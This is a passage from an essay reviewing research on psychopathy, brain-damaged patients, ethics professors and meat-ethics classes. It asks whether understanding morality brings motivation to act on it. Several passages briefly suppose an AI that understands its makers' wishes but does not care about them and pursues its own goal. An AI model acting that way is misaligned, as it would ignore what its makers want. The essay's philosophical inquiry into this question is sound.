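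Psychopaths were more forgiving than non-psychopaths when Grace killed her friend by mistake. Young and colleagues suggest that most people know she is innocent but react to the death, so they blame her a little anyway. Psychopaths may react less and judge her by her intentions alone. They may instead fix on the stated intention and pay less attention to information that conflicts with it. The difference was only just significant, but in the direction the researchers had predicted. It was about 0.6 standard deviations, and a study the size of the Dutch one would miss a difference that size more often than not.

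Forgiving Grace doesn't necessarily show a failure to understand morality. The jar said "sugar", and plenty of thoughtful people would not blame her at all. Young and colleagues raise the possibility that the psychopaths gave the more rational answer. However, a man who assumed that everyone judges by intentions alone would make poor predictions about ordinary people. He might be surprised that the dead woman's family could hardly bear to speak to Grace. The study can't show whether the prisoners would make this mistake, because Young and colleagues asked them only for their own ratings.

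Psychopaths' moral judgments may also differ more from other people's when the harm is emotional. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can learn without any emotional response to a victim. It therefore separated judgments about frightening people from judgments about injuring them, and found that psychopathy affects judgments about causing distress. The participants came from the general community, though those who scored high on psychopathy reported more bullying, threats and use of force to get money.

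### Personal standards and society's standards

Most of these studies asked people either what they would do or what they thought was right. Neither question distinguishes someone who doesn't know the accepted answer from someone who knows it and disagrees. Luke and Gawronski (2021) came closest to making this distinction in *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments*, by comparing judgments based on people's own standards with judgments based on what people thought society considers right or wrong.

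If people high in psychopathy understood morality as well as everyone else but didn't accept it, they would have unusual personal standards but normal beliefs about society's standards. If they misunderstood what society expects, their beliefs about society's standards would be unusual too. The questions about society therefore test understanding, while the questions about personal standards only partly test adoption, because a person can sincerely hold a standard and have little motivation to live up to it.

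Luke and Gawronski also wanted to know why people gave the answers they did. In the trolley cases, someone may say yes because they care about the number of lives, because they don't much mind breaking the rule against killing, or because they generally prefer acting to doing nothing. To separate these, they used a method called the CNI model, which presents each dilemma in four versions. One dilemma puts you in charge of a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. Suppose a group of people says yes to the proposed action this often:

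- Give her a medicine that will kill her but stop a virus deadly to children and the elderly: 40%
- Give her the same medicine when the virus only causes stomach cramps: 20%
- Send her home for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps: 80%
- Send her home for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading the deadly virus: 60%

In both pairs, making the consequences better raises the share who say yes by 20 percentage points, so the group's sensitivity to consequences, C, is 0.2. In the second and fourth versions, acting does more harm than good, but a moral norm forbids the action in the second (don't kill her) and requires it in the fourth (save her). The share who say yes is 40 points higher in the fourth. In the model, norms affect only people whose answers consequences have not already settled, so (1 − C) × N = 0.4, which makes N, the sensitivity to norms,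 0.5. In the second version, 20% say yes even though acting does more harm than good and a norm forbids it. The model includes a general preference for acting to account for these answers, so (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I) = 0.2. That makes I, the preference for doing nothing, 0.5, which means the group has no overall preference either way.

Luke and Gawronski found that psychopathy was related to differences in both personal standards and beliefs about society's standards. The two also played different roles in different parts of the model. So people high in psychopathy differ from others partly in what they believe society's standards are, not just in whether they accept them.

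That result counts against the simplest version of the claim, but it may not mean that psychopaths are ignorant. People often assume that others share their opinions, so someone who minds less about breaking a norm may guess that society minds less too. Their answers can also differ from other participants' without being wrong. To find out who understood society better, researchers would have to compare each person's beliefs with what members of that society say.

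The method is also disputed. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* argues that the dilemmas are ambiguous, and that a minority of participants who read them differently from the experimenters could change the conclusions. For instance, a participant might refuse to send the student home because she thinks there is a norm against exposing travellers to a virus. The model would then count her as less sensitive to norms even though she was following one. The paper illustrates some of its criticisms with psychopathy data from Luke and Gawronski.

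### How good is the understanding?

The psychopaths in these studies understand ordinary questions of right and wrong well. They know that deliberate harm is wrong, can take into account what a person believed and intended, and can usually tell which wrongs would still be wrong if the rules changed. The case for a deficit is strongest for judgments that depend on how a victim feels. Even there, the evidence comes mostly from small samples or from people outside prison, and a reasonable person might defend some of the unusual answers.

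None of this shows that psychopaths understand morality as well as anyone, which the argument requires. Researchers have mainly asked psychopaths to make moral judgments about short stories. They have seldom tested how well psychopaths can predict ordinary people's judgments of unfamiliar and difficult cases.

But the argument needs only one person who understands well enough, and group averages don't show whether there is one. Five of the 20 psychopaths in Wisconsin judged accidents at least as harshly as the average for the other prisoners. In the forced-choice study, performance depended heavily on intelligence, and the total psychopathy score did not predict it, so an intelligent psychopath would probably have done better than a less intelligent man who wasn't a psychopath. Some psychopaths very likely understand everyday morality as well as most of the people they live among. It is harder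 to establish whether any of them understands it without being moved by it at all, because that depends on what they feel and want as well as on the answers they give.

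## Whether psychopaths lack the motive or lack the judgment

Much of the evidence that psychopaths don't care about morality comes from research on empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. On the standard picture, a psychopath can tell that his victim is terrified, but her terror doesn't trouble him. Radecki, Kiehl and Cecchetti (2023), who studied 804 men in prison, call reduced affective empathy a hallmark of psychopathy. It is also part of the diagnosis, because one of the 20 items that raters score on the PCL-R is whether the prisoner is callous and lacks empathy.

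### Counting 1,672 results

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Sonya McLaren, Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava tested the belief that psychopaths lack empathy in *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025). They reviewed 66 studies, published between 1980 and 2023, of empathy in people assessed with the PCL-R or a related checklist. The studies covered 5,711 people and reported 1,672 results, of which only 182, about 11%, were statistically significant. The other 1,490 were null results, meaning that any difference found was too small to rule out chance. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence for the belief.

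Reviewers usually combine studies in a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes and gives more weight to larger studies. But more than a third of the 66 studies left out some of the statistics this requires, and over a fifth of all the test results were missing altogether. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, a summary for clinicians, quotes the reviewers' estimate that around half the results in a meta-analysis would have been absent or filled in from incomplete information. The reviewers therefore counted the significant and nonsignificant results instead.

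A count like this can rule out a large, general deficit. The studies averaged about 87 participants. If psychopathy correlated at −.3 with every measure of empathy, studies of that size would get a significant result about four times in five, but they got one about one time in nine.

But the count can't show that there is no deficit. If psychopathy had nothing to do with empathy, about 5% of the results, or 84, should have come out significant by chance, and the studies reported 182. One would expect roughly that many if the correlation were −.2 on one measure in seven and zero on the rest, or if it were about −.08 on all of them. (These figures are only approximate, because the studies varied in size and many of the results came from the same people.)

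Larsen and his co-authors thought the surplus was better explained by researchers analysing their data in several ways and finding something significant in one of them. They pointed out that 89% of results were null in the studies best able to detect an effect, compared with 81% in the studies least able to. A real effect should turn up more often in the stronger studies, so this is a good reason to distrust some of the 182.

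The count also mixes tests of different things. In an emotion recognition test, the participant looks at faces or videos and names the emotion. The standard picture predicts that psychopaths do this as well as anyone else, so these null results support the claim that they understand other people. Only null results on affective empathy count against the claim that they don't care. Researchers most often measure empathy with questionnaires, and a manipulative prisoner may know which answers make him look kind. The reviewers warned that many of the tools have doubtful or unknown validity, which makes a null result less informative.

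The reviewers also noticed that most of the high scorers did about as well as others on the tests, even though a clinician had already judged them to be short of empathy as part of the checklist. The reviewers took this to mean that clinicians' impressions may be wrong. But the clinicians and the tests may have been measuring different things. A test measures what a man can do when a researcher asks him to think about someone's feelings, while his prison file records how he treated people without being prompted.

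### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

In his 2025 book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen argues that courts and prisons should stop using the diagnosis. *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?*, a Marshall Project interview with him, reports his findings that people with high psychopathy scores can show empathy, can benefit from treatment and are not significantly more likely than other prisoners to commit new crimes after release. He traces the belief that treatment makes psychopaths worse to a 1992 study of a Canadian institution where staff had stripped patients naked, shut them in a closet for days and given them hallucinogens.

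Larsen is equally sceptical about the claim that psychopaths have abnormal brains. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, an excerpt from the book, he describes how he and three colleagues collected 38 studies of brain structure and found that 64% of the studies' 791 results were null. They then looked at 45 review articles covering the same research. On average, only 9% of the results mentioned in a review were null, and 19 reviews mentioned no null results. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, also found mostly null results for a brain region that researchers have linked to psychopathy.

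In an earlier commentary, *So, Is Psychopathy Simply a Big Juicy Nothingburger?*, Larsen suggested that the people clinicians call psychopaths are normal human beings who do bad things. He was responding to the philosopher Heidi Maibom, who had argued that psychopaths differ from other people only in how much empathy they have. Larsen reasoned that when researchers find no significant evidence of a difference, clinicians who thought they saw one must be mistaken. But failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none, which is also why the Dutch study of 14 psychopaths couldn't show that their moral judgments were normal.

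Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist consulted by the Marshall Project, objected that every society has needed to identify people who are habitually violent and exploit others. He complained that Larsen offers no other theory of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. The lack of a better theory doesn't make the old one true, but Richards is right that these people would still exist without the diagnosis, and Larsen doesn't deny that some people do horrendous things.

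His conclusion is less damaging to the argument about AI than it may appear. If people with high scores have a disorder that removes moral motives, they are an unusual example of understanding without caring. If they are normal people who behave very badly, then normal people can know what morality requires and disregard it. The second possibility makes such cases more common, but it also makes it less likely that any of these people lacks moral motives entirely, since most people have some.

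### Words without a reaction

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends much of the standard picture, although he helped run the study in which offenders identified the acts that were wrong regardless of the rules. Larsen also cites a 2013 review by Jana Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong as evidence that psychopaths are not severely impaired in their moral capacities. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that psychopaths can say that murder is wrong but thinks they don't appreciate that it is. Many legal systems draw the same distinction and may excuse a defendant whose mental disorder prevented him from appreciating that his act was wrong, even if he knew it was illegal.

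To test for appreciation, Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators borrowed a method from research on unconscious racial bias. If someone automatically dislikes wrongdoing, seeing the word "murder" should make them more likely to respond negatively to whatever comes next. Prisoners with low psychopathy scores showed this effect. In prisoners with high scores, it was much weaker or absent for moral wrongs, though they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. The responses took less than a second, which makes them hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that psychopaths use moral language only in inverted commas, to manipulate people or fit in.

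This is better evidence about caring than a questionnaire, because it doesn't rely on what the prisoners say about themselves. But the comparison with racial bias counts against his conclusion. Many people sincerely believe in racial equality but have automatic reactions that don't fit the belief, and we don't usually deny that they make a real judgment about equality. If their judgment can be real without the matching reaction, a missing reaction to "murder" can't by itself show that a psychopath's judgment isn't real. It also doesn't show that he has no motive to avoid killing, because people can act on principles they no longer feel anything about. An experienced surgeon, for example, may not flinch at blood but still work hard to stop the bleeding.

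### Empathy on request

A third group of researchers thinks psychopaths can empathise but seldom do unless asked. This would explain how the same person can be charming on one occasion and brutal on another.

In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders in Groningen, in the Netherlands, and compared the results with those of 26 other people. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes the three parts of the experiment. Participants first watched short films in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, and were told to watch as they would a favourite film. They then watched the films again while trying to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched each participant's own hand in similar ways, including slapping it, to find which parts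 of the brain responded to real touch and pain.

During the first viewing, those parts of the brain were less active in the offenders than in the other group. When the researchers asked participants to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Valeria Gazzola, one of the team, suggested that people with psychopathy might have a reduced tendency to empathise but still be able to when a situation requires it.

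The study's findings consist entirely of brain activity, so they can't show that the offenders felt anything. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this kind of interpretation somewhat speculative for that reason. The researchers also had not yet established whether psychopaths switch their empathy on and off by themselves to suit the occasion.

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* reports a similar result with unpleasant pictures. Prisoners with scores above 30 responded weakly when they simply looked at the pictures. When the researchers told them to make their emotional reactions as strong as possible, their brain responses rose to about the level low scorers reached without trying. There were hints that the gap also narrowed when prisoners were told to dampen their reactions. If so, part of the change may have come from paying closer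 attention rather than from deciding to feel something.

Asking psychopaths to imagine another person's pain doesn't always produce a typical response, though. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 male prisoners photographs of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. They told the men to imagine some of the accidents happening to themselves and others happening to someone else. The 37 men who scored 30 or more on the psychopathy checklist had typical brain activity when they imagined their own pain, but unusual activity when they imagined another person's. Men with more of the personality traits on the checklist, such as callousness, also had weaker responses in two brain areas involved in emotion.

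Different instructions may explain the disagreement. Meffert's team told people to feel what the actor was feeling, while Decety's told them to imagine an accident happening to someone else, which a person can do with little feeling. Decety's study was also much larger. All three studies depend on brain scans, and Larsen's count suggests that researchers should be slow to trust any single brain-scan result.

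The prisoners in Decety's study seemed to react normally to the thought of crushing their own fingers. That result fits poorly with a theory in Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026), which summarises a review of studies in the general population. It suggests that people with psychopathic traits may tolerate pain better and so fail to appreciate how much they hurt others, which would make them partly ignorant as well as uncaring.

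The best evidence that psychopaths don't use an ability they have comes from a computer game. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* describes the game, in which a cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls. Sometimes the figure can see all the dots the player sees, and sometimes some of them are behind it. Most players find it harder to say how many dots they can see when the figure sees a different number, because they can't help taking its view into account.

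Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, gave a task of this kind to men in maximum security prisons in Connecticut, using a figure dressed as a prisoner. The figure's view did not interfere with the psychopaths' answers in the usual way, but they could answer accurately from the figure's point of view when told to. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* adds that the men with high psychopathy scores who ignored the figure most were also more likely to have assault convictions.

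Counting dots is very different from caring about a victim, and a correlation with assault doesn't show that the missing habit causes violence. Even so, the experiment measured behavior rather than brains, and it measured the ability and the habit separately in the same prisoners. *Thinking about Others' Minds* interprets the result as showing that psychopaths take another person's perspective only when it helps them reach a goal.

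Anyone who says that psychopaths understand but don't care has to rule out inattention. A man who never thinks about his victim's feelings while robbing her may be inattentive rather than indifferent. If he would stop as soon as someone drew his attention to her fear, he would be a poor example of knowing and not caring.

*Feeling, caring, knowing* described acts of aggression to boys and asked how much the consequences would matter to them. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than other boys about the victim's feelings, especially when the aggression was a deliberate way of getting something. These were only the boys' own reports, but a boy trying to make a good impression would hardly claim to care less. Since the question drew their attention to the victim, inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

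### Wanting to be a good person

Someone may also do the right thing without feeling much empathy, because they want to be honest or fair. Psychologists call the importance of such traits to a person's self-image "moral identity". In *Moral identity in psychopathy*, Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) asked visitors to a research website how strongly they agreed that, for example, being caring, fair and hard-working "is an important part of who I am".

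People who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire had a much weaker moral identity. Among 204 volunteers, someone one standard deviation higher in psychopathic traits tended to be about half a standard deviation lower in moral identity, after adjusting for age, sex and education (standardised coefficient −.55). A different questionnaire covered moral traits such as honesty and non-moral ones such as being funny or athletic. People with higher psychopathy scores were less attached to the moral traits but, overall, about as attached as others to the non-moral ones, so they did not simply have a vaguer sense of who they were.

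Glenn and colleagues tested whether psychopathic people have a weaker moral identity because they judge acts differently. They gave 214 new volunteers sacrificial dilemmas and asked whether the harmful act would be "morally appropriate", rather than whether they would do it. People who scored higher on psychopathy approved of more sacrifices. But controlling for those answers barely changed the link between psychopathy and moral identity, from −.57 to −.54. The answers added almost nothing to how well psychopathy scores alone predicted moral identity.

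This result is what we would expect if the motive can be weak while the judgment stays much the same, and it is closer to the original claim than most of the research on empathy. But the study has two serious limitations. The website's visitors scored 46 on average on a psychopathy scale that runs from 26 to 104, so few of them could have resembled the men in the prison studies. Some of the correlation may also come from overlap between the questionnaires, since someone who admits to lying and manipulating people is unlikely to call honesty an important part of who he is.

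### Are unmotivated judgments moral judgments?

If better research showed that some psychopaths give normal answers to moral questions but have no moral motives, externalists could say that these people understand morality without caring about it. Internalists would say that they lack the judgment as well as the motive.

The philosopher Victor Kumar argued in 2016 that both sides beg the question about psychopaths, just as they can about an imagined amoralist such as Eugénie. No experiment on psychopaths can settle the dispute while each side uses its own theory to interpret the results.

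Kumar's solution was to treat moral judgment as a natural kind, a category that scientists discover rather than simply define. People once recognised gold, for example, by its colour and weight, but chemists found out what samples of gold have in common underneath and can now rule out lookalikes that would have fooled a jeweller. If moral judgment is a natural kind, psychologists can study ordinary people to learn what their moral judgments have in common, then check whether psychopaths' judgments have it too.

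Kumar took the answer from research on moral and conventional rules. Ordinary people treat moral wrongs as serious, wrong in other places too, wrong whatever authorities say, and a matter of fact rather than taste. None of these features involves motivation, so the test doesn't favour either side in advance. Psychopaths seemed to have trouble with the distinction, and Kumar concluded that their capacity for moral judgment is impaired but partly present. He called what they make "proto moral judgments" (quoted in Sackris, *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*). If Kumar is right, psychopaths can't refute internalism, because it makes no prediction about people who only partly make moral judgments. He still thought internalism had a problem, because it doesn't explain why psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired.

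Kumar's method improves on arguing from definitions, but his verdict depends on evidence that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventional ones. That evidence came largely from a small study by James Blair in 1995, and a larger, later study of 109 offenders did not find that total psychopathy scores affected performance. Anyone who accepts the later result could use Kumar's test to conclude that many psychopaths make full moral judgments.

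Sackris makes a more basic objection, arguing that people use one general capacity for judgment on every subject and that no part of the brain is reserved for morality. If so, he thinks, it makes little sense to say that someone's moral judgment is damaged while the rest of their judgment works normally. But a general capacity can fail on one subject because something it needs is missing. A person who has lost the sense of smell will be a bad judge of wine, though nobody has a special part of the brain for judging wine. Psychopaths' moral judgment might suffer in the same way if moral judgment normally relies on feelings they don't have.

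If psychopaths only half understand morality, as Kumar concludes, the hopeful side could reply that this may be why they are only weakly moved by it, and that someone who understood it fully would care. This reply fails if "understanding" means being able to describe morality and predict what it requires, because most psychopaths seem to do that fairly well. The reply is stronger if understanding includes seeing for oneself that cruelty is seriously wrong, but then an AI's skill at predicting people no longer shows that it understands morality.

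### A warning about the evidence

Philosophers have been surprisingly confident about what psychopaths are like. Sackris quotes Jesse Prinz as saying that psychopaths "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't", and reports that Michael Smith also denied that they make moral judgments in the ordinary way. Jalava and Griffiths criticised this confidence in their 2017 article *Philosophers on Psychopaths: A Cautionary Tale in Interdisciplinarity*. According to Sackris, they observed that philosophers had been especially drawn to Blair's work without good reason.

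This could easily happen because Blair's findings were clear and seemed to bear directly on an old philosophical dispute, while many of the studies that contradicted them had small samples and dull results. Most review articles on the brain research also left out nearly all the null results, so they did not give a balanced picture. Clinical descriptions can also mislead. Hervey Cleckley wrote that one of his patients couldn't even see that other people were moved by love or horror, but psychopaths would make very poor manipulators if this were true of them in general.

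The warning applies equally to people who cite psychopaths in arguments about AI, especially if they rely on the Dutch study. The sceptics' claims also need checking, because Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths wrote many of the sceptical papers together, including the review of empathy and the count of missing null results. The agreement among those papers therefore doesn't come from independent teams.

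### Which version is still usable?

Psychopaths vary too much for the evidence to support saying that, as a group, they understand morality perfectly and are not moved by it at all. PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots* reports a study that linked different psychopathic traits to different failings. Egocentric people had less concern for others, but their ability to understand and share others' feelings was relatively intact. Callous people neither shared others' feelings nor felt much concern. People prone to breaking rules and losing their temper had more trouble understanding what others felt. Only some combinations of these traits resemble an AI that understands its makers but doesn't care what they want.

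A more modest version of the analogy works without the diagnosis. A man who cheats lonely widows out of their savings has to know what each of them hopes for and what would make her suspicious. He also has to know what she and her family would condemn, because his story has to hide it. He understands all this well enough to use it against people he has only just met. Courts regularly convict swindlers like this, whether or not they would score above 30 on a psychopathy checklist.

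The comparison holds whether or not the swindler judges fraud to be wrong, as long as he can predict what his victims want and what they would condemn. Showing that he has no motive to treat them decently is harder, because he may sometimes feel guilty and ignore it. He is therefore a counterexample to the claim that anyone who understands what people want will act on it, but not to the weaker claim that understanding always produces at least a slight motive to do so. The weaker claim would do little to reassure an AI's makers if the motive were never strong enough to change what the system did.

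The prison experiments suggest another comparison, with a person who can work out what others think and feel when asked but doesn't take it into account when deciding what to do. Good questions about other people would show that he had this ability, but not whether he used it when nobody was asking.

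## Other human cases, including some where understanding changes conduct

Some people begin to act against what they know about right and wrong after a brain injury. The damage is usually in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and neurologists call the condition "acquired sociopathy". Unlike psychopaths, these patients once behaved normally, so their families can describe what changed.

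### Brain damage and moral knowledge

The best-documented patient is a man researchers call E.V.R. According to *Impaired social response reversal* (2000), he was a successful professional until he developed a tumour beneath his frontal lobes. Afterwards he could still reason well, but he couldn't hold a job and kept making poor decisions without learning from them. He needed two hours to get ready for work, and some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair.

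In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported tests of whether E.V.R. had forgotten how people ought to behave. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict the consequences of different actions, and reason about moral dilemmas of the kind Kohlberg used. He did at least as well as healthy people, so he apparently still knew how to live sensibly, even though he had stopped doing it.

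In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) called patients like this "walking counterexamples" to internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation. In her account, they have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgments but aren't inclined to act on them.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, proposed an explanation. She thinks this part of the brain connects moral thinking to the systems that produce emotion and motivation. An adult who loses the connection keeps the beliefs, much as someone with damage to the hippocampus keeps old memories but can't form new ones. If moral beliefs motivate people only because of how their brains happen to be wired, then the link is not a necessary one. (She adds that people who suffer the damage in early childhood never learn moral concepts properly,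 so humans may need some emotional response to acquire moral understanding in the first place.)

Roskies was answering Michael Cholbi, who suspected that the patients reason about moral claims without believing them. They might accept that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong too, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replied that someone who accepted only the conditional couldn't say whether selling people is wrong, but these patients answer such questions the way other people do.

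Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defended internalism in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. According to Roskies, internalists can reply that the people in these cases lack moral concepts, use moral words only in inverted commas, or are motivated after all. She credits Kennett and Fine with versions of all three replies. The first is hard to reconcile with E.V.R.'s test results. The second would need to explain why a man who had made ordinary moral judgments for years would start using the same words differently after an operation.

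The third reply is the most convincing, because a person can fail to act without lacking a motive. A man who spends two hours getting ready for work presumably wants to go to work. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, points out that these patients neglect their own interests as badly as other people's. In a standard gambling test, players choose cards from four packs, two of which offer large wins and even larger losses. Healthy players soon learn to avoid those two packs, but patients with this damage keep choosing them and lose. Jasser concludes that they have trouble acting on norms of every kind, and that the missing motive isn't specifically moral.

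Jasser also lists difficulty turning abstract claims about what people should do into practical knowledge of what to do oneself. Internalists could therefore also reply that E.V.R. may have judged correctly what a person in a story ought to do but never reached the judgment "I ought to do this now", which is the one they expect to motivate him.

The patients' understanding is also probably impaired in some ways. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that they were worse than others at reading emotion from nonverbal signs. Roskies accepts that they have trouble recognising emotions and noticing a faux pas, though they can work out what someone else believes. She and Jasser disagree about whether the patients can tell moral rules from conventional ones.

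E.V.R. is still good evidence that a person can keep a great deal of moral and social knowledge while losing the ability to live by it. But he is a poor model for Bensinger's genie, which pursues its own goal very effectively. E.V.R. had no rival goal and could barely pursue any goal.

### What ethics professors eat

Professors of ethics can generally hold down a job, and they have spent years thinking about what people ought to do. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 of them with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked everyone to rate various kinds of conduct as morally good or bad, and then asked what they did themselves. The groups differed most in their opinions about eating the meat of mammals, such as beef and pork:

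| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that regularly eating it was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. These figures don't show that ethics changes only what people say. The ethicists' opinions evidently had some connection with what they ate, since 27% of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it at that meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. And with groups of this size, the true difference in meat-eating between ethicists and professors outside philosophy could be anything from zero to about 18 percentage points.

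Still, more than a quarter of the ethicists who condemned the practice had just done it. Most of them probably did have a motive to avoid it, but other motives outweighed it, as with the co-workers who have an affair while believing that it's wrong.

On other subjects, the three groups behaved much alike. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students, and each group answered a little under two on average. Ethicists voted about as often as the others, according to public records. They were more likely to approve of giving blood, but among those eligible, about the same small share of each group had donated in the past year or two. Professors' reports of their own behavior were also unreliable. Of 122 who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three messages, only 31% had answered them all.

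*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019) found a similar pattern among 417 professors in Germany, Austria and other German-speaking areas. Ethicists behaved no better than the other professors on the great majority of issues, but they held stricter views about eating meat and reported eating less of it.

These surveys test whether expert knowledge of ethics adds anything, and it seems to add little. They can't show that moral understanding has no effect, because chemistry professors understand ordinary morality too. Schwitzgebel has suggested that ethicists, like most people, model their behavior on that of the people around them. An ethicist may become convinced that eating meat is wrong and keep eating it because her colleagues do.

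### Students who bought less meat

Given these results, Schwitzgebel expected that a single philosophy class would have no detectable effect on what students ate. His collaborators Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who had both taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy substantially less of it. The three tested this on 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020, *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*).

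About half the students read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering factory farms cause animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film with footage from such farms. The other students read and discussed an article by Singer about giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards.

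Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The effect lasted at least several weeks. The researchers found only one student who seemed to have become a vegetarian. Most of the change came from many students eating a little less meat.

There were reasons to be cautious. The researchers couldn't assign every student at random, and vegetarians led all the discussions about meat. Students also received vouchers for a campus restaurant, and 90% of those who used them bought meat, whichever topic they had studied.

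Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the study with teaching assistants who mostly ate meat, and showed the film to only half of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, but didn't change among students who hadn't taken the classes. The fall was about as large when the teacher ate meat as when the teacher was a vegetarian. It was smaller among students who hadn't seen the film, from 30% to 25%, and only just statistically significant. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in these classes, so the comparison between students who saw the film and those who didn't is weak.

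Other researchers have had similar results with different arguments. Jalil and colleagues taught economics students in California about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat fell from about 58% to 54% of these students' purchases but crept back up by the end of the year. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023) reports that a later trial produced a drop of 5.6 percentage points that showed no sign of reversing.

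In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (2025), Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues showed people in Edinburgh a film and then gave them a café voucher. Of those who watched a film about the environmental harm caused by meat, 73% chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of those who watched one about renewable energy. The comparison included only 39 people, and posters had invited them to a film about sustainability, so many of them probably already cared about the environment.

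Changing people's diets is still hard. Hankins and colleagues cite studies in which teaching changed people's knowledge, attitudes and intentions but not what they ate. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* is a review of 35 papers, and its title states its view.

### Why the classes had an effect

Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that Cokelet takes the first Riverside study to show that rational thinking can change what some people do. After the class, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But students who agreed more strongly bought only slightly less meat than the rest (a correlation of −.13), so it is hard to say how much the thinking mattered. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have been upset by what they learned,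 or encouraged by classmates who took vegetarianism seriously.

One plausible explanation is that the class gave students new information about something they already cared about. Rachels did not need to persuade them that suffering is bad, since most people already dislike cruelty to animals. But a student who has never wondered where her chicken sandwich comes from may not have connected it with cruelty. In the second study, 37% of students already agreed before the class that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, and the discussion may simply have prompted them to act on that view. Hume could accept all of this, since the students' basic desires would not have changed.

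The students who read about charity don't fit this explanation well. Singer argued that money spent on luxuries could save the life of someone in poverty, and most students presumably care about saving lives too. Yet after reading him they were, if anything, slightly less favourable to giving than students who hadn't. Perhaps their motive was relevant but too weak for the cost, since Singer was asking for hundreds of dollars, while Rachels's readers could respond by buying a meal without meat.

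Nobody has tested the explanation directly. Researchers could test it by asking students, several weeks before the class, how much they care about animals. If the explanation is right, purchases should fall most among those who care but know little about farming, and hardly at all among those who don't care.

### Living among believers

Anthropologists who study religion often learn to think like the people they live with. In the 1920s, E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa, who answered important questions by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. He ran his household the same way and remarked that it worked as well as any other method he knew. He understood Zande ideas about witchcraft well enough to explain them to outsiders, but wrote that witches as the Azande conceived them couldn't exist.

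But he later admitted that he had half believed in witchcraft while he was there, because a person who has to act as if he believes something ends up partly believing it. Tanya Luhrmann noticed a similar process when she joined groups of witches and magicians in London in the 1980s. Newcomers gradually began to see ordinary events as signs that magic worked, often without noticing the change. She called this "interpretive drift". She felt drawn towards belief herself but did not become a believer.

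Edith Turner took part in a healing ritual in Zambia in 1985 and saw what she believed was a spirit leaving the patient's body. She spent much of her later career arguing that anthropologists should accept that spirits are real. She was also a Catholic convert, so the idea of a spirit world was not new to her.

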